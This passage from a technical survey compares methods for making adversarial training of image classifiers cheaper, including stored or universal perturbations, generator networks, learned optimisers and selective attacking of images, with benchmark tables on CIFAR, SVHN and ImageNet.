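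- FGSM-BP starts from the perturbations of the previous batch, which belong to other images.
- FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch.
- FGSM-MEP also keeps a running sum of the signs of each image's past gradients, and uses it to update the starting point.

All three add a penalty on the squared difference between the model's outputs at the starting point and at the final adversarial example. The penalty raised training time from 51 to 73 minutes. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of the final ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10.

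| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 42.08% | 47.17% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 42.84% | 46.83% |
| Running sum (FGSM-MEP) | 43.26% | 49.00% |

PGD training reached 48.93% in 265 minutes, and the full method matched that in little more than a quarter of the time. The stored perturbations explain only part of this result. Either an adversarial start or the penalty was enough to prevent the collapse, and with the penalty, two of the three adversarial starts were barely better than a random one.

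As published, the equations for FGSM-MEP and FGSM-EP produce the same perturbations, so FGSM-MEP's advantage of about two points must come from chance or from details of the code. Jia and colleagues, and a follow-up paper, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), attribute it to the use of gradients from all previous epochs. But the update multiplies the old sum by 0.3 and adds the sign of the new gradient, which is +1 or −1. The old sum can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 in size, so it contributes at most 0.43 and can't reverse the new sign. The method uses only the sign of the result, so adding the old sum doesn't change the perturbation.

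FGSM-BP is the most surprising version because it prevents the collapse even though it reuses perturbations from unrelated images. *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024) offers an explanation based on random crops. A perturbation built up over many crops of an image can't depend on exact pixel positions, so it has to work on all of them. In the paper's tests, ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their strength when moved from an image to shifted copies of it, while those built up by FGSM-PGI worked about equally well on the original and the shifted copies.

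If the starting point is so general, each image may not need its own. Pan and colleagues tried a single starting point for the whole dataset, one per class, and a pool of 50 to 300 from which a small extra network selects one based on the image's features. All three methods still take an FGSM step for each image.

| Starting points | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per image (FGSM-PGI) | 48.97% | 26.50% | 17.56% |
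| One for the dataset | 48.67% | 26.50% | 18.07% |
| One per class | 48.77% | 26.48% | 18.33% |
| Chosen by features | 49.18% | 26.63% | 18.56% |

These are AutoAttack accuracies for the best checkpoints. The four options are nearly equal on the CIFAR datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, the FGSM-PGI figure is the one Jia and colleagues published, while Pan and colleagues used weight averaging in their own runs, so averaging may explain the gap. Pan and Yao compared these methods under equal conditions, and a later section gives their results.

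### How much storage reuse takes

A perturbation has as many values as its image. At one byte per value, the perturbation takes up about 3 kilobytes for a 32×32 color image and about 151 kilobytes for a 224×224 color image.

| What the program stores | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K at 224×224 | 1.3 billion images at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perturbation per image | 154 MB | 193 GB | 196 TB |
| One perturbation and one running sum per image | 307 MB | 385 GB | 391 TB |
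| One perturbation per class | 31 KB | 151 MB | No fixed classes |
| One perturbation in total | 3 KB | 151 KB | 151 KB |

Storing the values as 32-bit numbers would quadruple these figures. With a budget of 4/255 and rounding to whole pixel levels, each value in a perturbation has only nine possibilities and would fit in half a byte.

The stored perturbations for CIFAR-10 fit in a GPU's memory. Those for ImageNet fit on a disk, but the program must read and rewrite all of them every epoch. Jia and colleagues considered this impractical and tested only FGSM-BP on ImageNet, because it needs just one batch of perturbations. At a budget of 8/255, their ResNet-50 reached 14.3% accuracy under PGD-50 after 63.7 hours of training on eight V100s. Free training reached 12.9% after 127.7 hours, and FGSM with a random start fell to zero.

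Storing perturbations for 1.3 billion images would take about 200 terabytes and would be a major engineering project. Carrying perturbations between epochs helps only if the model trains on each image several times, so the store would be useless in a single pass over a web-scale dataset.

### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a classifier fail on most images. It suits an attacker who can't compute a new perturbation for each image. It usually needs a larger budget than a perturbation made for one image. On ImageNet, for example, it may need a budget such as 10/255, while 2/255 is often enough for a perturbation made for one image.

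In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) trained models against such patterns, using one perturbation δ for the whole dataset. For each batch, their program updates the weights on the perturbed images, averages the image gradients over the batch, and moves δ by ε times the sign of the average. This takes two passes per image. A faster version uses a single backward pass for both updates and takes about as much computation as ordinary training. It was the forerunner of free adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times in a row because each image needs its own perturbation. Universal training doesn't need these repeats because every batch improves the shared perturbation.

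The table shows what this protects against on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The per-image figures for the first two models come from the free-training experiments above.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal attack | Accuracy under per-image PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, two passes | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, one pass | 93.5% | 86.1% | Not reported |

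Universal training beat PGD-7 training against universal attacks and reduced clean accuracy much less, but the model was not robust to ordinary per-image PGD. Averaging the gradients over 128 images keeps only the directions that harm many of them, so the model never trains on the worst perturbations for any particular image. Accuracy under per-image PGD also depended on how δ was updated. With the Adam optimiser instead of the sign step, it was only 2.6%, although accuracy under universal attacks was almost the same, at 91.6%.

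On ImageNet, one-pass universal training protected less well against a universal attack than the two-pass version. AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier, had 3.9% accuracy under this attack after ordinary training, 28.3% after one-pass universal training and 42.0% after two-pass universal training.

### Examples made against fixed models

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes its adversarial examples from other models that have already finished training. Since those models never change, the program can make the examples once and store them. The method was meant to defend against black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the model's weights and makes examples using a substitute model.

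Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, added FGSM and PGD examples made against one undefended model to the training data, then attacked the trained model with ten-step PGD. In the table, SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Examples from an undefended substitute | Examples from a PGD-trained substitute | Examples from the model's own weights |
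|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.65% | 93.91% | 88.12% | 0.00% |
| SVHN, 0.05 | 95.30% | 93.88% | 54.81% | 2.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | 87.17% | 85.19% | 67.41% | 11.35% |

The three models lost little accuracy when the attacker's substitute was undefended, like the model that supplied the training examples. An attacker who knew the weights broke all three almost completely, as expected with stored examples. Wang and Yu used only one source model, and training with a larger and more varied set might have worked better against substitutes, but the models would still be vulnerable to an attacker who knew their weights.

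Keeping the weights secret also protects the model less than tests with an undefended substitute suggest. An attacker who first trains a robust substitute can cut accuracy on SVHN to 54.81% without seeing the weights. Wang and Yu found that, for the other training methods they tested, the most damaging substitute was usually a second model trained the same way. They didn't test such a substitute against ensemble training, so its black-box accuracy could be even lower.

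## Neural networks that generate the perturbations

Instead of a store of past perturbations, an attack can use an amortised generator, a neural network that takes an image, sometimes with other information, and outputs a perturbation for it. PGD starts its search from scratch for every image, but a generator uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns from attacking one image can help it attack others. It is called "amortised" because the computation spent learning those weights is spread over all later attacks. Language models trained as attackers, which a later section covers, apply the same idea to text.

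Early generators were designed to attack classifiers. Baluja and Fischer introduced adversarial transformation networks in 2017, and Xiao and colleagues introduced AdvGAN in 2018. As Wang and Yu describe them, both methods train a generator to raise the loss of a classifier with fixed weights while keeping the altered images similar to the originals. AdvGAN uses an extra network to judge the similarity. Once trained, the generator attacks a new image in one forward pass, without gradients from the classifier.

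Generating perturbations with a neural network works much better against undefended classifiers than against robust ones. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) trained AdvGAN generators against ordinary and PGD-trained classifiers at a budget of 8/255. The table gives classification accuracy.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | AdvGAN | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.42% | 10.89% | 0% |
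| | PGD-trained | 87.25% | 84.98% | 45.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 79.22% | 4.14% | 0% |
| | PGD-trained | 59.78% | 55.39% | 22.78% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.92% | 45.30% | 0% |
| | PGD-trained | 90.74% | 88.10% | 41.38% |

AdvGAN lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained classifiers by only two to five points, while PGD-20 lowered it by 37 to 49. Adversarial training needs an attack that stays strong as the classifier becomes robust. The generator therefore has to keep training alongside the classifier, and it may need more information than the image alone provides.

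### Training the generator and the classifier together

Joint training replaces the search for δ in the formula of Mądry and colleagues with a search for generator weights:

min over θ of max over φ of E[ L(θ, x + ε · g(φ, a), y) ]

Here g is the generator, φ its weights and a its input. The generator usually ends with a tanh function, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. Multiplying by ε then keeps the perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget without a projection. The maximum is now outside the average, so one set of generator weights must produce the perturbations for all the images, unlike in the original formula, where the maximum is inside and each image has its own worst perturbation.

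In the simplest version, the training program does the following for each batch:

1. Run the generator to get a perturbation for every image.
2. Run the classifier on the perturbed images and compute the loss.
3. Run a backward pass through the classifier and on into the generator, which gives gradients for both θ and φ.
4. Change φ to raise the loss and θ to lower it.

If the generator's only input is the image, each update takes one pass through the classifier, as in ordinary training, plus one pass through the generator.

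Wang and Yu adapted this set-up from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. In their version, the second network is the classifier, and it trains on clean and perturbed images with equal weight.

### Limited capacity and lag

A generator can fall short of the worst case for two reasons. If J(θ, φ) is the average loss on the generator's perturbations, the total shortfall is

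E[max over δ of L] − J(θ, φ) = capacity error + lag,

where

capacity error = E[max over δ of L] − max over φ of J(θ, φ),

lag = max over φ of J(θ, φ) − J(θ, φ).

The capacity error remains even with the best possible generator weights, because the network is too small or its input lacks necessary information. The lag is the difference between the best weights and the current ones. It arises because the classifier changes at every update and the generator has to catch up.

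The curved two-feature classifier from the first section illustrates the capacity error. Its score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6 + 40(x₁ − 0.6)². The inputs (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) both have the true label "yes", and with a budget of 0.1, the worst allowed point for both is (0.5625, 0.6), where the score is −0.056. Reaching it takes a perturbation of (−0.0375, 0.1) from the first input and (0.0625, 0.1) from the second. A generator that receives only the label has to output the same perturbation for both. The one with the highest average loss is (0.0125, 0.1), which leaves both scores at +0.044, so the classifier still classifies both inputs correctly, and more training won't help the generator. A generator that also receives x₁ can fool the classifier on both inputs by outputting (0.5625 − x₁, 0.1).

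A generator can lag behind even the linear classifier. In the earlier example of a stored perturbation going stale, a weight update changed the worst perturbation from (−0.1, +0.1) to (−0.1, −0.1). A generator that had learned the old perturbation would keep producing it until its own updates corrected it. But a generator has the advantage that each batch updates it for all images, while a stored perturbation is updated only when its image comes up again.

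Wang and Yu tested the effect of capacity by comparing four generators on CIFAR-10. They first trained each generator against a fixed, ordinary classifier with 91.59% clean accuracy, then trained new classifiers jointly with each type of generator.

| What the generator reads | Accuracy of the ordinary classifier under the generator | Accuracy under PGD-10 after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Image (8 filters) | 31.07% | 33.56% |
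| Image (64 filters) | 6.08% | 33.38% |
| Random noise | 45.27% | 35.16% |
| Class label | 11.17% | 37.70% |

The generators differed greatly in strength against the fixed classifier, whose accuracy PGD-10 reduced to 1.32%. The label generator did well even though it can produce only ten patterns, one per class. Yet the jointly trained classifiers were about equally robust, and those trained against the weakest generators were slightly more robust than those trained against the strongest. Generator capacity therefore wasn't the main limit in these runs. Wang and Yu concluded that each network's step size and number of updates mattered more than the generator's architecture.

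They also directly observed the generator lagging behind the classifier. When both networks took one step at a time, training reached points where the generator seemed unable to improve, though more steps would have made it stronger. They therefore gave the generator five gradient steps on each batch before each classifier update. They also penalized classifier updates after which the generator could quickly raise the loss again.

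This remedy removes much of the computational saving. Every generator step needs a forward and backward pass through the classifier. With five generator steps, each update takes at least seven such passes, including those on the clean and perturbed images but not counting the generator's own computation. On MNIST, Wang and Yu used 25 generator steps per classifier update, which is more than most PGD attacks need.

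Their main CIFAR-10 classifier had 91.08% clean accuracy and 44.28% accuracy under PGD-10. Their PGD-trained classifier had 75.30% and 41.16%, but it was a weak baseline, since Mądry and colleagues had achieved much higher clean accuracy with a larger network. On MNIST, PGD training was more robust than joint training, with 92.92% accuracy under PGD-10 compared with 87.09%.

### Giving the generator a gradient

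The gradient of the loss with respect to the image depends on the classifier's current weights, so a generator that takes this gradient as input can adjust immediately when the weights are updated. For the linear two-feature classifier, the generator only needs to learn to perturb each feature in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which stays correct when the weights change.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, tested how much this helps. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 for 100 epochs against each of three generators:

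- one that reads only the image;
- one that reads the image and the gradient of the loss at the clean image, the same gradient FGSM uses;
- a two-step version that applies the gradient-reading generator, computes a new gradient at the perturbed image, and applies the generator again.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The accuracies for each generator method are the worst of five runs.

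| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | Not reported | 294 |
| Generator, image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| Generator, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | Not reported | 1,311 |

Training against the image-only generator produced a classifier that was as accurate on clean images as an ordinary one but had no robustness. It had learned to resist its own generator's perturbations but not other adversarial examples. Wang and Yu's classifier, also trained against an image-only generator, kept 44.28% accuracy, though under a shorter attack. Much of the difference probably comes from their extra generator steps, which reduce the generator's lag behind the classifier.

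The generator became a strong attacker when it was given the gradient. The classifier trained against the one-gradient version had 49.68% accuracy under that generator, compared with 51.17% under PGD-20 and 47.72% under PGD-100, so a single use of the generator lowered accuracy more than 20 steps of PGD. For the two-step version, accuracy was 52.71% under the generator and 52.12% under PGD-100. These comparisons favour the generators because each had trained against its classifier from the beginning, but that is true of every generator in joint training. If the generators were stronger attackers than PGD-10 while using only one or two gradients, that would explain why the classifiers could be more robust after less computation.

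The time saved was modest. An ordinary training epoch took 107 seconds. The one-gradient method took 5.8 times as long, the two-step method 7.6 times, and PGD 12.3 times. FGSM training, which also computes just one gradient for the attack, takes only about twice as long as ordinary training. Adding the gradient to the generator's input lengthened each epoch by 324 seconds, about three times the length of an ordinary epoch. This may be because the program also differentiated through the gradient itself, which requires extra backward computation.

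### How well the result holds up

The CIFAR-10 comparison depends on a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues took its accuracy from earlier work instead of training the model themselves. Dong, Deng and colleagues later trained the same architecture with PGD in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), using early stopping and a better setting for weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Their model reached 54.52% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the best generator result.

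Dong and colleagues also tried to reproduce the generator results with the published settings but failed, then trained the method on a WideResNet-28-10 with their own settings. Its accuracy was 48.55% under PGD-20 and 47.14% under PGD-100, compared with 50.03% and 49.40% for PGD training, though its clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher. The original advantage over PGD therefore depended on details of the set-up.

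The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence for the method, because Jiang and colleagues trained that baseline themselves. Accuracy under PGD-100 was 22.06% with PGD training, compared with 26.69% for the method with one gradient and 29.75% with two steps. Part of this lead may come from a weak baseline, since Dong and colleagues reached 25.40% with PGD training on a smaller network.

The tests also predate AutoAttack, and PGD may have overstated the robustness of at least one classifier. Jiang and colleagues tried a slimmer generator that shrinks the image inside the network, which cut the one-gradient epoch from about 620 seconds to 480. The resulting classifier had 53.02% accuracy under PGD-20, higher than with the full generator, but only 42.72% under the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which uses differences between class scores instead of cross-entropy. The ten-point gap between two attacks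 with the same budget suggests that PGD missed adversarial examples. With the full generator, the CW attack was weaker than PGD, so the problem doesn't affect every version of the method.

They also combined a generator with adversarial interpolation training, which perturbs each image using another image and softens its label. This gave 79.20% accuracy under PGD-100 on CIFAR-10. That figure is hard to believe, because even the top RobustBench model scores lower under AutoAttack. A stronger test would probably have given a much lower accuracy.

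### Generating a distribution of perturbations

A generator with one output per image trains the classifier against one point in the allowed range. Dong and colleagues have the generator describe a whole distribution of perturbations instead. For each pixel value, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. The program draws a random number r from a standard normal distribution and computes

δ = ε · tanh(μ + σr).

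The generator's weights change to increase

E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] + λ · H,

where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and λ is 0.01. Without the entropy term, the spread would tend to shrink to zero, because the average loss over a distribution can't exceed the loss at its worst point. The method would then become ordinary adversarial training.

Following Jiang and colleagues' finding, this generator takes as input the image and the gradients at both the clean image and the FGSM example. Each attack therefore needs two passes through the classifier before the training pass.

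Dong and colleagues compared the generator with a version that searches for μ and σ separately for each image, using seven steps with five random samples in each. They also tried an implicit version, in which the generator takes random noise along with the image and gradients and outputs a perturbation directly. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if the classifier classifies it correctly under all six test attacks.

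| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Accuracy under all six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| Distribution, separate search per image | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| Distribution, generator | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| Distribution, implicit generator | 88.00% | 51.23% | 49.81% |

Comparing the separate search with the first generator gives the most direct measurement of amortisation's effect, because both optimise the same kind of distribution. The separate search took nearly five times as long as PGD-7 training, while the generators took a little over half as long as PGD-7. Replacing the search with a generator therefore made training roughly nine times faster, but lowered robust accuracy by about half a percentage point. Dong and colleagues suspect that the generator's limited capacity caused the drop.

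The generator's lead over PGD depends on how well the baseline is tuned. With early stopping and better weight decay, PGD training of a WideResNet-34-10 reached 54.20% accuracy under PGD-100 and the generator method reached 54.58%, which reduced the lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. That gain is small, but nearly halving the training time without losing robustness would still be useful.

They also retrained generators against classifiers with fixed weights, to measure the capacity error with lag largely removed. Against a PGD-trained classifier, the generator reduced accuracy to 50.46%, close to the 50.03% under PGD-20. In Baytaş and Deb's tests, AdvGAN, which does not take gradients as input, barely reduced such a classifier's accuracy. The two generators differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that attacking a robust classifier requires information about its gradients.

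### Generators that read only noise

Baytaş and Deb took the opposite approach and removed both the image and its gradient from their generator's input. The generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, which the program adds to an image. They argue that this design makes the perturbations more varied and keeps the generator small.

The generator also has a different training objective, which is to increase the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal representations of a batch of attacked images and those of the clean batch. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The classifier's loss includes the same distance as a penalty, so training the classifier pulls the representations back together.

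The measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The number after CW is its number of steps.

| Test attack | Noise generator | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| PGD-7 | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| PGD-20 | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD-100 | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| CW-20 | 41.21% | 46.99% |
| CW-100 | 27.54% | 46.54% |

The noise-generator model seems almost 12 points more robust than the PGD-trained one under PGD-20, but it is 19 points less robust under CW-100. After the first 20 attack steps, the PGD-trained model's accuracy barely changes, while the noise-generator model's keeps falling.

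Most of the measured robustness comes from the penalty, not the generator. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 57.50% to 24.55%. The distance comes from feature scattering, an earlier method that shows a similar pattern. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a feature-scattering model had 68.81% accuracy under PGD-100 but only 37.40% under all six attacks together.

### Learned optimisers and attack settings

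A network can also learn to improve the steps of a search rather than replace it. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) began with evidence that PGD's fixed step size is inefficient. On MNIST, they chose each step size by trying a large step and halving it until the loss rose enough. Training with this attack raised accuracy under ordinary PGD-10 from 87.33% to 88.71%. The repeated trials were too slow for regular use, so they trained a network to choose the steps.

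Their optimiser is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one attack step to the next. It handles each pixel value separately, using the same weights. At each step, it combines the current gradient with ten numbers from its memory and outputs a change to the pixel value. The network has 120 weights, of which 10 are for the gradient, 100 for updating the memory and 10 for the output.

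Ordinary recurrent networks also have constant terms, called biases. Xiong and Hsieh removed them because they would move the perturbation away from a maximum even where the gradient is zero. To train the optimiser, they add up the classifier's losses after each of the ten steps, with each loss multiplied by its step number. This sum rewards early progress but gives the most weight to the final result.

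The table gives the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy under any of the test attacks. TRADES adds a term to the training loss for the difference between the classifier's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Network | Training loss | PGD steps | Learned steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Standard | 40.75% | 42.89% |
| VGG-16 | TRADES | 45.94% | 47.23% |
| WideResNet | Standard | 45.13% | 45.98% |
| WideResNet | TRADES | 52.68% | 54.11% |

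The gains were consistent but small, and training took about twice as long as with PGD. However, the learned attack was stronger than PGD for the same number of steps. Against the PGD-trained VGG-16, accuracy was 41.07% after ten learned steps, 42.32% after ten PGD steps and 40.75% after 100 PGD steps. A learned optimiser could therefore save time if it needed far fewer steps, but all the training runs in this comparison used ten.

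Xiong and Hsieh also tested L2L-DA, an earlier method that repeatedly applies a convolutional generator and rewards it for varied perturbations. The generator has 500,944 weights. Training with it took 1,972 seconds per epoch, compared with 269 for the learned optimiser, and was far slower than training with the PGD search it replaced. The resulting classifiers were also less robust than those trained with PGD, with 34.27% accuracy for VGG-16 and 44.19% for the WideResNet. Xiong and Hsieh argue that convolutional generators have too many weights to train easily alongside a changing classifier.

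LAS-AT (Jia et al., 2022) keeps the PGD update rule but learns its settings. A strategy network reads each image and chooses the perturbation budget, step size and number of steps for attacking it. The method aims to improve robustness rather than reduce computation, since it still runs the chosen PGD steps and also has to train the strategy network.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) predict the input gradient from a forward pass alone. This makes attacks faster but often weaker, and the predictor may need refitting whenever the model changes.

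### The problem of larger images

Critics often object that generators don't scale to ImageNet. The joint-training experiments with convolutional generators described here used images of at most 32×32 pixels, and Wang and Yu left ImageNet to future work.

Computation is one obstacle. The main generator of Jiang and colleagues runs every layer at full image resolution. If each of its residual blocks has the usual two convolutions, it needs about 1.6 million multiplications per pixel. That comes to 1.6 billion for a 32×32 image, about a quarter of the 6.7 billion in a forward pass through WideResNet-34-10. For a 224×224 image, it comes to 78 billion, about 19 times the 4.1 billion in a forward pass through ResNet-50, which shrinks the image in its first layers. At that size, running the generator once would take more computation than several full PGD steps.

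A generator for ImageNet would therefore have to shrink the image internally or use far fewer filters. Jiang and colleagues found that shrinking made joint training less stable. Passing the original input directly to the last layer stabilised training, but they still judged the slimmer generator less effective overall. A larger image also gives the generator more pixel values to coordinate, which could increase the capacity error and the lag.

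The learned optimiser doesn't grow with image resolution, because it applies the same 120 weights to every pixel value. Xiong and Hsieh ran it on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, with a ResNet-18. But it still needs a gradient from the classifier at every step, so it doesn't remove the most compute-intensive part of PGD training on large images.

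## Perturbing only part of the training data

A training program can reduce computation by attacking fewer images instead of making each attack faster. It can leave the other images clean or drop them from the training set. Either choice assumes that some images contribute much more to robustness than others.

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, tested this assumption by sorting images into three kinds according to how the current model handles them:

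- outliers, which the model misclassifies even without an attack;
- boundary images, which it classifies correctly until an attack changes them;
- robust images, which it classifies correctly with or without an attack.

A small MNIST network trained with seven-step PGD reached 90.6% robust accuracy. Further runs left one of three kinds of image (boundary, outlier or robust) clean and used zero to seven steps on the other two. With boundary images left clean, robust accuracy never reached 40%. It peaked about one percentage point above the original 90.6% with outliers left clean, and at 89.2% with robust images left clean. These runs saved no computation, because sorting the images took a ten-step attack on every one.

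### Choosing images within each batch

To save time, BulletTrain must predict whether each image is an outlier, a boundary image or a robust image before attacking it. It identifies outliers with a forward pass on the clean image. For the rest, it computes the variance of the predicted class probabilities, which is low when the prediction is uncertain. It treats the images with the lowest variance as boundary images and the others as robust, with a cut-off based on robust accuracy in recent batches. Boundary images get ten attack steps, robust images get two, and outliers get none.

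On CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss, an average of 28% of the images were boundary examples, 54% were robust and 18% were outliers. Boundary examples get 10 attack steps, robust examples get 2 and outliers get none, for an average of 3.9 steps per image. Adding the training pass brings the total to 4.9 passes, compared with 11 for full training, and training ran 2.2 times as fast. Accuracy under PGD-100 with ten restarts was 54.32%, compared with 54.33% for full training.

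BulletTrain's results were less favourable under AutoAttack. In *Less is More*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that it lowered ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 49.06% to 47.93% with TRADES, and from 46.94% to 43.77% with MART, a loss that puts extra weight on misclassified images. BulletTrain does not perturb those images, which may explain the larger drop with MART.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a fixed share of each batch and leave the rest clean. Their main rule uses the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The chance of selecting an image is proportional to

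1 / (|margin| + a small constant).

For four images with margins of 0.5, −0.5, 2 and 8, the chances of being chosen on a single draw are about 43%, 43%, 11% and 3%. Because the sampling uses the margin's absolute value, a narrowly misclassified image is as likely to be chosen as one classified correctly by the same margin.

Their other rule, gradient matching, computes the weight gradient for each clean image and the cosine between that gradient and the batch's average gradient. A higher cosine makes an image more likely to be chosen, and a negative cosine excludes it. Both rules start after two epochs of random selection, because early predictions are unreliable. The training loss adds the average loss on the attacked images to a weighted average loss on the whole clean batch.

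| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD-40 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.98% | 0.00% | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| PGD on every image | 97.78% | 91.14% | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| PGD on 25%, random | 97.37% | 88.98% | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| PGD on 25%, by margin | 98.11% | 91.25% | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| PGD on 25%, by gradient | 98.26% | 90.77% | 73.48% | 32.19% |

The margin rule matched full PGD training on both datasets, while gradient matching was only two points better than random selection on CIFAR-10. But the test attack was probably weak, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier kept 11.55% accuracy under it, and PGD at 8/255 normally reduces such a classifier to about zero.

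A later replication was much less favourable to the margin rule. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, compared several rules that each select 30% of a batch. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50. IDS selects by loss, and AGAT is the paper's own method.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
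|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on every image | 36.09% | 14.21% | 8.81% | 18.7 |
| Random | 31.00% | 8.73% | 7.83% | Not reported |
| Margin | 31.46% | 13.37% | 6.05% | 98.6 |
| IDS | 32.21% | 13.23% | 7.39% | 24.0 |
| AGAT | 37.85% | 18.74% | 13.70% | 16.3 |

Selecting images by margin was hardly better than selecting them at random on CIFAR-10, and worse on Tiny-ImageNet. It also took five times as long as attacking every image. Computing a margin takes only a forward pass, so most of that time is probably due to the implementation.

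A margin can also mislead because it ignores how quickly the scores change around an image. Suppose an attack can reduce one image's margin of 2 by 50 per unit of perturbation, and another's margin of 1 by 5 per unit. With a budget of 0.1, only the first can be misclassified, yet the margin rule favours the second. AGAT instead measures the change in the model's scores between an image and a randomly altered copy, divided by the distance between the two, and attacks the images with the highest ratios. The copies are flipped, shifted or partly erased, so they lie far outside a budget of 8/255. The ratio is therefore only a rough guide to how quickly the scores change within that budget.

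AGAT's lead over full PGD training also needs a stronger test. The baselines were weak (the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached only 83.46% clean accuracy), and Asante and colleagues report no AutoAttack results.

### What attacking half a batch saves

With PGD-10, attacking half the images takes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 passes per image instead of 11. Scoring an image adds about a third of a full pass if it needs only a forward pass, and roughly a full pass if it uses gradient matching. The table gives average passes per image in the original dataset.

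| Treatment of the images | PGD-10 | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack all | 11 | 2 |
| Attack a random half, leave the rest clean | 6 | 1.5 |
| The same, choosing with a forward pass | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, choosing with a full pass | 7 | 2.5 |
| Drop a random half, attack the rest | 5.5 | 1 |

Scoring is free if the training loss already needs a forward pass on the clean images, as TRADES does.

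Ye and colleagues say their method saves up to half of the attack computation, but the saving should be larger if we count passes. Attacking a quarter of the images takes an average of 2.5 passes per image, training on the attacked versions takes 0.25, and the clean loss takes 1, for a total of 3.75 instead of 11. However, the measured time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 255.6 to 198.5 minutes. AGAT saved 13% on CIFAR-10. Small attack batches can leave a GPU underused, which is also why BulletTrain saved no time in tests by Zhan and colleagues.

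### Dropping images altogether

A coreset is a small weighted subset chosen to stand in for the whole dataset. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, choose a subset S and weights γ to minimise

‖ Σ over all i of gᵢ − Σ over j in S of γⱼgⱼ ‖,

where gᵢ is the weight gradient for the attacked version of image i. If four images have gradients (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), one image of each type with a weight of 2 reproduces the total exactly. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so the program uses a greedy search and only the gradients of the last layer. It must also attack the whole dataset to obtain those gradients, so it usually selects a new coreset only every 10 or 20 epochs.

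Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the remaining training error depends on how well the subset matches the full gradient. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works for them.

A WideResNet-28-10 reached 42.16% robust accuracy in 1,364 minutes with a coreset of half of CIFAR-10, and 45.49% in 2,713 minutes with all the data. Training on all the data for half as many epochs took 1,024 minutes and reached 48.86%. Shortening the schedule was therefore a better way to save time than using a coreset, probably because it reduced robust overfitting. Combining the two cut the time to 523 minutes and reached 48.98% robust accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

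Smaller subsets lose more robustness. Li and colleagues used a similar gradient-matching method to select 30% of CIFAR-10. Training was three times as fast, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 49.06% to 42.19%.

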